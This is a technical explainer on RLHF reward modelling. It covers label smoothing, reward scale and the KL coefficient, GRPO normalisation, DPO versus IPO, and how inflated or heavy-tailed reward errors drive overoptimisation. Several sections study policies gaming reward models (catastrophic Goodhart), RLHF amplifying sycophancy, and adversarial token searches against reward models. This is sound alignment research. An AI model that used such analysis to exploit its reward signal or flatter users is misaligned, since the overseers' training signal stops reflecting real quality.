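The model may replace correct labels with its own mistakes. Suppose a label is right but the model gives it a probability of only 20%. With b = 0.7, the label becomes 0.44, which favours the wrong response. At this setting, a single update reverses every label to which the model gives a probability below 29%. Once labels and predictions agree, the training loss can no longer reveal the error.

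The same mechanism also repairs wrong labels, so its value depends on which is wrong more often when the label and the model disagree. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses and averaged their margins for each pair. The average margin was negative, favouring the rejected response, in about 25% of the training pairs. They also had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. It agreed with the recorded label in 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest average margins, 54% of pairs with averages near zero, and only 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages.

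Strong disagreement therefore often points to a bad label, assuming that GPT-4 doesn't share the reward models' biases. But this evidence comes from the average of ten models, while iterative data smoothing relies on one model that may have trained for only one epoch. Zhu and colleagues found that unsuitable labels could harm the model, so after every epoch they restored the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They also found that larger models improved more after the first epoch, perhaps because these models estimate the labels more accurately.

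### Targets from votes and ratings

If several annotators judge each pair, their votes can provide the target. A vote of four to one gives a target of 0.8 and a best margin of 1.39. A unanimous vote still gives an infinite margin, but adding one fictitious vote for each response, which has the same effect as a uniform Beta prior, prevents this. The best margin is then 0.69 for a single vote, 1.79 for five unanimous votes and 4.6 for 100. Uniform smoothing with ε = 0.1 would give 2.2 in all three cases.

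Ratings can also provide targets. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) sets the target to σ(γm), where m is the difference between the two responses' ratings and γ is a constant. The loss is lowest when Δ = γm, so m determines where the margin should stop, whereas the margin term pushes the margin past m.

The constant γ then sets the reward scale. With ratings from 1 to 10, the largest possible difference, 9, gives a best margin of 4.5 for γ = 0.5 and 19.8 for γ = 2.2, so a finite margin can still be very large. For AI ratings, Kim and colleagues chose γ by validation accuracy, although log loss against individual human choices would be a better guide to the reward scale.

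They used GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback and, in a second dataset, the difference in net votes between replies on Reddit. This difference also depends on how many people read the thread, so it measures preference strength less directly than vote shares do.

For separate reward models trained on UltraFeedback, the soft targets raised average RewardBench accuracy from 63.6% to 65.7% with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 73.3% to 74.6% with a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 64.1% on reasoning but rose from 64.7% to 70.0% on difficult chat pairs. When the reward models chose the best of 256 responses, the soft targets raised the average answer score on MT-bench, a ten-point conversation benchmark, from 5.16 to 5.28 with the smaller model and from 7.40 to 7.45 with the larger one, small gains that must come from better rankings.

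The evidence on calibration and overfitting comes from policies trained directly on preference pairs. On several existing human preference datasets, soft targets lowered the expected calibration error of the 7-billion-parameter model from 0.198 to 0.097. With ordinary labels, the average margin on validation pairs rose sharply in the third epoch and the MT-bench score fell, while with soft targets the margin stayed moderate and the score rose. The final scores were 7.53 with soft targets, 7.40 with ordinary labels and 7.12 with uniform smoothing at either ε = 0.1 or ε = 0.2. Lowering the targets was apparently not enough without the information in the ratings.

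### Smoothing in reward model training

Smoothing seems to help a reward model on some pairs more than others. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on subsets of Anthropic's data. On the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, training loss without soft labels quickly approached zero while validation loss rose, and soft labels improved performance considerably. Soft labels had almost no effect on ambiguous pairs. This is consistent with how smoothing changes the gradient, which falls from 0.5 to 0.4 at a margin of zero but reverses direction at a margin of 5.

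Correcting bad labels can make the scale grow faster. In ordinary training, most predicted probabilities were near 0 or 1 after about 10,000 steps. When Wang and colleagues flipped the labels of the 10% of pairs with the lowest average margins, this took about 5,000 steps.

In their full training runs, they smoothed only the pairs with negative average margins and added a margin term to all pairs. PPO without a KL penalty was more stable with the resulting reward model than with the plain one. Flipping the suspect labels had a similar effect, so the benefit probably came from reducing the influence of bad labels rather than from smoothing itself.

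Uniform smoothing has a weaker record. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, it lowered average accuracy for both base models. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that the plain Bradley-Terry loss consistently did better than several alternatives, which did not include label smoothing. Their data also had little noise to correct, because in about 73% of the pairs, another reward model had scored one response highest and the other lowest out of five.

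A newer approach keeps the preference labels unchanged and adds a second output trained on ratings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train a Bradley-Terry head and a second head that predicts ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Both heads use the same hidden states. When they optimised policies on prompts from a dataset not used in training, gold scores rose further than with the plain reward model, in both PPO and best-of-n sampling.

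The ratings fix the scale of the second head but not that of the Bradley-Terry head. Averaging the two heads' scores worked about as well as using the Bradley-Terry head alone, possibly because the Bradley-Terry scores were more spread out and dominated the average.

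## How reward scale interacts with the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), so multiplying every score r by a positive constant c has the same effect on that policy as dividing β by c.

### The trade-off curve for Gaussian scores

Suppose that the scores of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. Reweighting the responses by exp(r/β) gives a score density proportional to

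exp(−(r − μ)² / (2s²) + r/β).

Completing the square shows that this is a normal distribution with standard deviation s and mean μ + s²/β, so the optimal policy gains s²/β in mean proxy reward. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation s is the squared distance between their means divided by 2s², which here equals s²/(2β²). The policies have the same KL divergence as these score distributions, because the reweighting depends on a response only through its score.

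| Standard deviation s | β | KL | Gain in score | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Doubling the scale at fixed β quadruples the KL. Also doubling β, as in the last row, restores the original policy. Measured in standard deviations, the gain is s/β, or √(2 · KL), so the best gain available at a given KL doesn't depend on the scale. Uniform inflation moves the policy further along the same trade-off curve. The gold reward at each point on the curve also stays the same, so inflation does no more damage than a proportional reduction in β. The amount of damage depends on the reward model's errors, and is greater if they are heavy-tailed.

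The formula becomes unreliable when s/β is large. In the third row, the policy's average score is eight standard deviations above the reference mean, a level the reference policy would reach about once in 10¹⁵ responses. Nobody can check whether scores are still normally distributed that far out.

Changing the reward scale can reverse the direction of a change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. When optimisation is weak, the optimal policy changes the frequency of any trait by about the covariance between the trait and the reward, divided by β, so doubling the scores doubles the change. Under stronger optimisation, a few responses with extreme rewards can outweigh the average. Suppose that the reference policy agrees with a false belief half the time, that every correction scores 1,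 and that 99% of the agreeing responses score 0 while 1% score 5. At β = 1, the optimal policy agrees 48% of the time, slightly less often than the reference policy. If all scores double, it agrees 97% of the time.

### Why a tuned β doesn't transfer

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, reports poor results for KL coefficients of 0 and 2 and the best results at around 0.01 to 0.02. These values apply only to that reward model's scale. If retraining tripled every difference between scores, the equivalent range would be 0.03 to 0.06.

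*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) chose β ad hoc, so that the KL ended up in a range that seemed reasonable, and used 0.02 for most runs. It also shifted the rewards so that human-written summaries scored zero on average. This shift made rewards slightly easier to compare across runs but left their scale unchanged, so it doesn't make β transferable.

### Where the exact equivalence fails

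Multiplying the reward scale and β by the same factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but training usually stops well before reaching that policy. With s = 1 and β = 0.02, the Gaussian formula gives a KL of 1,250 nats (KL measured with natural logarithms). In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) aimed for 6 to 10 nats when they trained a language model to continue texts in a given style. Real scores probably don't stay Gaussian out to 1,250 nats, but limited training also contributes to the difference in KL. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy's reward for a known reward function by reweighting samples from the reference policy. After 2 million continuations, their trained policies still scored clearly below the optimum at the same KL, and longer training closed most of that gap in reward.

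A policy with two responses shows why scale matters less in a short run. Suppose that the reference policy gives each response with probability one half and that their scores differ by Δ. If u is the trained policy's log-odds of giving the better response, the gradient of the objective with respect to u is

σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)) · (Δ − βu).

Suppose a policy chooses between two responses whose reward scores differ by Δ, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2. Let p be the policy's probability of choosing the higher-scoring response and u the log-odds of that choice. With a KL coefficient of β, the optimum is u = Δ/β. Training starts at the reference policy, where u is zero and β has no influence on the gradient. Progress later slows because the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches 1. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimum is 10, but gradient flow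 on u takes a training time of about 270 to reach 5 and roughly 50,000 to reach 9. Doubling the scores moves the optimum to 20, yet after a training time of 270, u has reached only 6 instead of 5.

The learning rate matters because a reward of c · r with KL coefficient β produces gradients c times as large as a reward of r with coefficient β/c. Plain gradient descent follows the same path in both cases, but c times as fast in the first. Adam cancels most of this difference, except where the gradients are so small that its stability constant affects the step size.

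Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, PPO removes the incentive to raise the probability of a good token further. With ε = 0.2, that happens after the token's log-probability has risen by about 0.18, whether the response scored 2 or 20, so very large scores can't speed up learning in proportion.

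PPO also trains a value function, usually with a squared-error loss, to predict the reward. Multiplying rewards and predictions by c multiplies this loss by c² but the policy loss only by c. If the policy and value function share weights, a larger reward scale therefore gives the value loss more influence. Lambert notes that developers often start the value function from a copy of the reward model. If they then divide the rewards by 5 but leave the copy unchanged, its first predictions are five times too large.

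*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) provides evidence that training settings can matter more than the coefficient. Çağatan and Akgün replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy's responses. The optimal policy again depends only on the score divided by the coefficient. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters all overoptimised, whatever the coefficient. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest model trained stably even with a coefficient of zero. With a KL penalty instead, the 6.9-billion-parameter model was stable at 10⁻⁶ and stayed close to the reference policy. They conclude that the effective KL budget varies with model size, although they ran only one seed per setting.

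### Normalising rewards before training

The simplest way to make β comparable is to fix the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues normalised each reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses. This was especially useful in their online experiments, where they retrained the reward model 19 times during policy training, each time with a new random final layer. Without normalisation, each retraining could have changed the effective β.

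*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) uses the same approach. The researchers ran the initial policy on all training prompts, estimated the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's scores, and used these to normalise the rewards during training. This let them compare different reward models at the same two values of β, 0.01 and 0.02.

A standard deviation over all prompts includes the arbitrary offsets between prompts. Suppose two reward models each have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, but only the second model's offsets vary between prompts, with a standard deviation of 3. The second model's overall standard deviation is √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.2. After normalisation, its scores within a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.32, and in the Gaussian case its optimal policy has one tenth of the first model's KL. Subtracting each prompt's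 mean before computing the standard deviation avoids this problem.

Dividing the rewards by a temperature fitted on held-out comparisons would give β a more concrete meaning. If the resulting margins are calibrated log-odds, then at β = 1 the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by the odds that annotators prefer the first. Dividing by the standard deviation wouldn't give β this meaning, because a narrow spread could come from either weak preferences or a short training run.

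### Adjusting β to reach a target KL

Instead of fixing the reward scale, developers can choose a target KL and let β adapt. Ziegler and colleagues introduced such a controller because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. At each update, it computes the relative error

e = (KL − KL_target) / KL_target,

limits e to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. If the policy has moved too far, β rises, and if it has stayed too close, β falls.

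In the Gaussian case, the controller settles at β = s / √(2 · KL_target), so tripling the reward model's scale triples β. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so this adjustment takes at least 56 updates, during which the policy can overshoot the KL target.

Developers who use adaptive control must still choose the KL target. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive controller, tried initial coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4, and discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20. The paper reports that higher KL values coincided with repetitive text that exploited the reward. The controller also acts on the average KL, so the policy can drift much further on some prompts than on others.

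According to Lambert, most modern implementations use a fixed β. Their results therefore depend on the reward scale unless another training step removes it.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) includes such a step. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, and each response gets the advantage

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation,

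which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. Multiplying all scores in the group by c leaves the advantages unchanged.

Dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores removes real differences in preference strength along with the scale. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do scores of 2.49, 2.50, 2.51 and 2.52. If the scores are calibrated, annotators would prefer the best response to the worst 95% of the time in the first group, but only 50.7% of the time in the second. Training treats both groups alike, even though the order in the second may be mostly noise.

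Dividing rewards by each prompt's standard deviation affects the KL penalty differently depending on the implementation. Lambert reports that many GRPO implementations add the penalty to the loss as a separate term, whereas many PPO implementations subtract it from the reward before computing advantages. If the penalty is separate, only the reward is divided. For a prompt whose scores have standard deviation s, the penalty coefficient is then effectively β · s, so the penalty is weakest where the scores differ least. If the penalty is part of the reward, the division applies to both equally, and their balance still depends on the reward scale.

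Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the effect of the division for rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If k of G answers are correct, the group's standard deviation is d = √(k(G − k))/G. They prove that the prompt's update equals d times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of the correct and the wrong answers. Without the division, the factor is d². For groups of eight, this gives:

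| Correct answers | Advantage of a correct answer in GRPO | Size of update with division | Size of update without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

After the division, an evenly split group still has the largest total update, but it is 1.5 times that of a group with one correct answer, down from 2.3 times. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that the division gives nearly unanimous groups the strongest signal, which is true of the advantage of a single unusual answer. On Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises very easy and very hard problems' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

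*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this extra weight a question-level difficulty bias and proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, adds that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. *DisCO* (2025) argues that Dr. GRPO still favours some questions because it weights each one by p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers.

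When every response in a group gets the same right-or-wrong reward, the standard deviation is zero and the group contributes nothing. Reward model scores almost never tie exactly, so dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies their small differences to the same scale as large ones. Without this division, the reward scale matters again, which is harmless for rewards fixed at 0 and 1 but not for scores that can drift. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* subtracts each group's mean and then divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch, which removes a common scale but lets prompts with larger differences keep more influence.

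### When the scores are too close together

When the reward spread is too narrow, the optimal policy barely differs from the reference policy. In the Gaussian case, with s = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the KL between them is only 0.02. Lowering β or scaling up the rewards fixes this. Uniform scaling doesn't fix the problem in Razin and colleagues' theorem, where scores are close together only among the policy's likely responses.

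The researchers tested the theorem's predictions on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on preference data, varying the share that came from the policy's own responses from 0% to 100%. They made a sixth, with perfect accuracy, by compressing the differences in gold reward between responses without changing the responses' order. All rewards were on the same normalised scale.

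| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model, 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Reward model, 0% own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |

The perfectly accurate but compressed reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models even worked better than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in proxy reward and at 0.83 with the increase in gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28 with the increase in gold reward. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers designed to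 be accurate and slow.

High reward variance doesn't guarantee a good policy. In a second experiment with public reward models, one model had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest increase in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and didn't produce the largest increase in gold reward. With longer training on a learned reward model, the gold reward also levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a lower KL.

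Reward variance also depends on the policy, since a reward model may separate one language model's typical responses well and another's poorly. Developers therefore need to measure it on responses from the policy they intend to train. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation would enlarge small differences, but it would enlarge errors just as much.

### When no β can restrain the policy

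Rescaling β can compensate for any finite inflation of the scores. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, examined what happens when the optimal margin is infinite. Their argument has five steps:

1. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF maximises the average log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.
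2. If everyone prefers response A to response B, the fitted margin Δ is infinite.
3. The factor exp(Δ/β) in the optimal policy's odds is then infinite too, so the policy never gives response B, whatever the finite value of β.
4. Small samples often look unanimous when the population isn't. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators all choose A with probability 0.51.
5. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model doesn't reach its infinite optimum, so its margins stay finite and the KL penalty keeps some force. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model and loses this protection.

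DPO trains the policy on preference pairs with the loss −log σ(βh), where

h = log [π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)].

The quantity h measures how far training has shifted the log-odds between the two responses from their value under the reference policy, and βh replaces the reward margin. A pair with a single label therefore has no finite optimum for h.

Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three possible responses, a, b and c, and one comparison of each pair, in which a beat both others and b beat c. After 18,000 steps with Adam, DPO had converged to always giving a, for every β they tried. They also state that if a response never wins, DPO drives its probability to zero. This is correct if the response has lost at least once, because all its comparisons are then losses. But the dataset they print for this experiment contains no comparison with the third response, and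 with that dataset the loss wouldn't change the third response's logit at all.

### A finite target

Azar and colleagues replace the log-odds of winning with the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. If there are two responses, the reference policy is uniform and everyone prefers the first response, then the first beats a randomly chosen response with probability 3/4 and the second does so with probability 1/4. The difference is 1/2, so the optimal policy gives the first response with probability σ(1/(2β)). This is 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10.

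The resulting method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), trains directly on pairs with the loss

(h − 1/(2β))².

IPO's loss is lowest at h = 1/(2β) and rises as h grows past that point. The target is half of 1/β because each comparison counts in both orders, with a target of 1/β when the preferred response comes first and 0 when it comes second. The implied reward margin is βh, so IPO's target margin is 1/2 for every pair with one label. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 would also make DPO's margin finite, but the margin would be 2.2, so the policy would move more than four times as far in log-odds as under IPO with the same β.

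The table compares the two methods for a single pair. It assumes gradient flow that starts from the reference policy and adjusts h directly.

| β | DPO, h at t = 100 | DPO, h at t = 10,000 | DPO, limit | IPO, target for h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 46 | infinite | 5 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 | infinite | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.4 | infinite | 0.05 |

Azar and colleagues are right about the limit, and they acknowledge that early stopping can reduce the overfitting. But β still affects a DPO run of ordinary length. At t = 10,000, the policy with β = 0.1 has moved 33 times as far as the one with β = 10.

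### Replies and later evidence

The fifth step of the argument probably overstates the reward model's role. A normal training run can easily produce a margin of 5, but at β = 0.05 the optimal policy then multiplies the reference policy's odds of the better response over the worse one by e¹⁰⁰, which effectively rules out the worse response. If RLHF policies still stay near the reference policy, limited policy training must explain much of that. Azar and colleagues also prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever the Bradley-Terry loss has a finite minimum, so the difference between the two methods comes from training, not from their objectives.

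IPO also leaves some probabilities unconstrained. Its loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so the probabilities of both responses can fall together while other responses become more likely. Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a unique solution requires the compared responses to cover everything the reference policy can produce. In their counterexample, one of three responses never appears in the data, so the loss fixes the ratio between the other two probabilities but not the probability of the third. Preference datasets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so this condition never holds for a language model.

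*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports a loss of performance that fits this explanation. Models were first fine-tuned on commonsense and mathematics data, then trained on Anthropic's preference data. Both DPO and IPO reduced performance on tasks largely unrelated to those preferences, which the paper attributes to a failure of KL regularisation. The paper's own method, which adds a separate penalty for moving away from the reference policy, kept the earlier performance.

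Other researchers still regard IPO as a remedy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the argument that removing the reward model removes a source of regularisation, and says that the squared loss restores it. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, also say that IPO keeps KL regularisation effective. Lambert is more cautious, and considers methods of this family still prone to overoptimisation.

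An unbounded margin doesn't always cause trouble. SimPO uses no reference policy and trains on each response's average log-probability per token. Çağatan and Akgün trace its target margin to Azar and colleagues' work, but SimPO subtracts the target inside the logistic loss, as Llama 2 does with its margin term, so the loss keeps falling after the margin passes the target. Çağatan and Akgün still found that SimPO trained reliably on fixed preference data, whereas the corresponding entropy-based objective often overoptimised when the policy learned from its own new responses. They suggest that the fixed dataset limits how far the policy can go wrong.

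## When inflated scores make overoptimization worse

Inflated scores can reduce the true reward that a policy earns in three ways:

- **Uniform inflation** multiplies every score by the same factor. At a fixed β the policy moves further from the reference policy, but along the same curve of gold reward against KL, so raising β by the same factor undoes the damage.
- **Uneven inflation** enlarges errors on rarely compared responses more than it enlarges correct differences. This lowers the curve itself.
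- **Extreme scores** on a few responses can dominate the average reward even if those responses stay rare. This also lowers the curve.

### A rare response with an inflated score

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with true rewards 1, 0 and 0, and the reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the third a score of s. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces the three responses in proportion to 0.50e, 0.49 and 0.01eˢ.

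| Score s | Probability of third response | Proxy reward | True reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0.5% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 3.8% | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 23% | 1.48 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 94% | 7.58 | 0.04 | 4.12 |

The reference policy has a true reward of 0.50. At s = 2 the ranking is already wrong, but optimisation still raises the true reward to 0.71. Above s ≈ 4.5 the optimised policy does worse than the reference policy.

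Changing β can't fully repair uneven inflation. With s = 2, the highest true reward at any β is 0.78, at β ≈ 0.51. With s = 8, the highest is only 0.53, at β ≈ 4.1. Changing β does repair uniform inflation. Multiplying the scores 1, 0 and 2 by four gives 4, 0 and 8, and the true reward at β = 1 falls to 0.47, but setting β to about 2.1 restores the full 0.78. A temperature fitted after training can't repair uneven inflation either, because, like β, it divides every score by the same number.

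Longer training can raise the third response's score, s, from 2 to 8 without changing the other two scores. Suppose many annotators have compared the first two responses, so their margin stays at its optimum of 1, while the third response has won its only comparison, against the first. If gradient flow adjusts only the third score, its lead over the first reaches 1 after about 2.7 units of training time and 7 after about 1,100.

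Early stopping helps here because the margin between two responses is at first proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). Zhu and colleagues prove this for one gradient step from equal scores, when each response has a separate score. In their example, options 1 and 2 are compared a thousand times, and option 1 typically has about 461 net wins even if it loses to option 3, which has one net win. Option 1 is therefore far ahead after one step, and option 3 overtakes it only later.

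Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem. If two responses drawn from the reference policy differ in true reward, the reward model in the table ranks them correctly 98% of the time, whether s is 2 or 8. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the worst of three responses has the highest score but a reference probability of 2%. The score still correlates positively with true quality under the reference policy.

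Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between learned and true reward by

√(1 + χ²) · (root-mean-square error on the training distribution).

The χ² divergence measures how far the policy's responses have moved from the reward model's training data, and it gives especially heavy weight to responses that were rare in that data. If the training responses in the example come from the reference policy, the error at s = 8 is √(0.01 · 8²) = 0.8. For the optimised policy, this error is multiplied by 9.4, which gives a bound of 7.5. The actual gap is also 7.5, because all the error is on one response. Tang and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, but this inequality doesn't need that assumption.

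### How extreme scores defeat a KL penalty

The KL penalty restrains the policy in the example because shifting 94% of the probability to a rare response requires a KL divergence of 4.12 nats. But a policy can also give extreme responses only occasionally. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when this makes the penalty useless.

Their answer depends on whether the scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of exceeding a score x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−kx) with k > 0. For any heavy-tailed distribution, they prove that another distribution exists with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. They choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scores above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean. If q is the original probability of those scores, the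 KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/q), which goes to zero as t grows because the tail is heavy.

The table shows this for c = 10 with two different tails. The mean score rises by about 15 with a heavy power-law tail, q = t⁻³, and by about 10 with a lighter exponential tail, q = e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of scores above t | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
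| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the power-law tail, the KL-penalised objective has no maximum for any finite β, because the policy can gain any amount of proxy reward while barely increasing the KL penalty. If the extreme scores come from errors and the true reward is light-tailed, the policy's true reward ends up no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

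Light-tailed errors are harmless if they are independent of the true reward. Write the proxy as V + X, where V is the true reward and X the error. The optimal policy's weight then factorises:

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β).

Because V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. At a given β, the policy's true reward is therefore the same as it would be without error, and the error only increases the KL. As β falls, the true reward keeps rising, without limit if V is unbounded. (This requires tails thinner than any exponential, since otherwise the optimal policy doesn't exist below some β.) If V and X are Gaussian with equal variance, the gain in true reward is 71% of the error-free gain at the same KL and never becomes a loss.

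An error that averages zero for every V can still limit how much optimization raises V if the error isn't independent of V. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Selecting ever higher proxy scores then mostly selects responses with large errors, which all have a V of at most 1. The average V approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because responses with V near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score. It stays bounded even though much better responses exist.

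The theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but not that training will find them. In the table's second row, the reference policy produces a response above the threshold once in 10¹² samples, so ordinary reinforcement learning would almost certainly never find one. Kwa and colleagues note that the result depends on training dynamics. They think KL and reward are more likely to both grow large, in which case the true reward may improve.

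### The tails of actual reward models

Multiplying scores by a constant doesn't turn a light tail into a heavy one, so uniform scale drift can't cause catastrophic Goodhart by itself. Kwa and colleagues examined whether real scores have heavy tails, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia reward model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling model.

The Pythia and Starling reward models each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The Pythia scores looked approximately normally distributed, but it was unclear whether the Starling scores were. The Starling scores did look approximately normal on 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama 7B chat model, which are closer to what a policy would produce. However, samples of this size reveal little about events rarer than one in ten thousand.

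Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only 0.019 in average reward (the paper prints 0.026) at a KL divergence of about 13 nats. A stronger search might find worse cases, but they found no sign that a policy could reach extreme rewards at low KL divergence.

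Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested a remedy that replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref over the policy's responses. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio first and then takes the logarithm, so a rare but enormous ratio counts for much more. For the power-law tail in the table, the order-2 divergence is 9.2, 13.8 and 18.4 at the three thresholds, so it rises while the KL divergence approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence to a fixed value also limits the gain in proxy reward for a wide class of heavy-tailed scores.

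Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train policies on rewards that they had deliberately made heavy-tailed, and on rewards distorted by token sequences that exploit a reward model's weaknesses. In both settings, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced the growth of the tails and kept proxy and gold reward closer together than a KL penalty did. Because they introduced the heavy tails or attacks themselves, these results support the use of Rényi penalties as a remedy but don't show that ordinary reward models need them.

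Best-of-n sampling offers some protection against overoptimization because it can make a response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. A response with probability 10⁻¹² under that policy therefore remains negligible at any practical n.

### How far optimisation can go

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the gold reward changes as a policy moves away from the reference policy. They expressed it as a function of d = √KL and fitted two curves:

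- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. Gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Halving b therefore doubles the peak gold reward for best-of-n sampling and moves the peak to four times the KL. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the curve correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

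Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. Independent Gaussian noise can't explain the decline, because the gold reward would then always rise with the proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues think errors in these reward models probably depend on the true reward, but they allow that the errors may be heavy-tailed.

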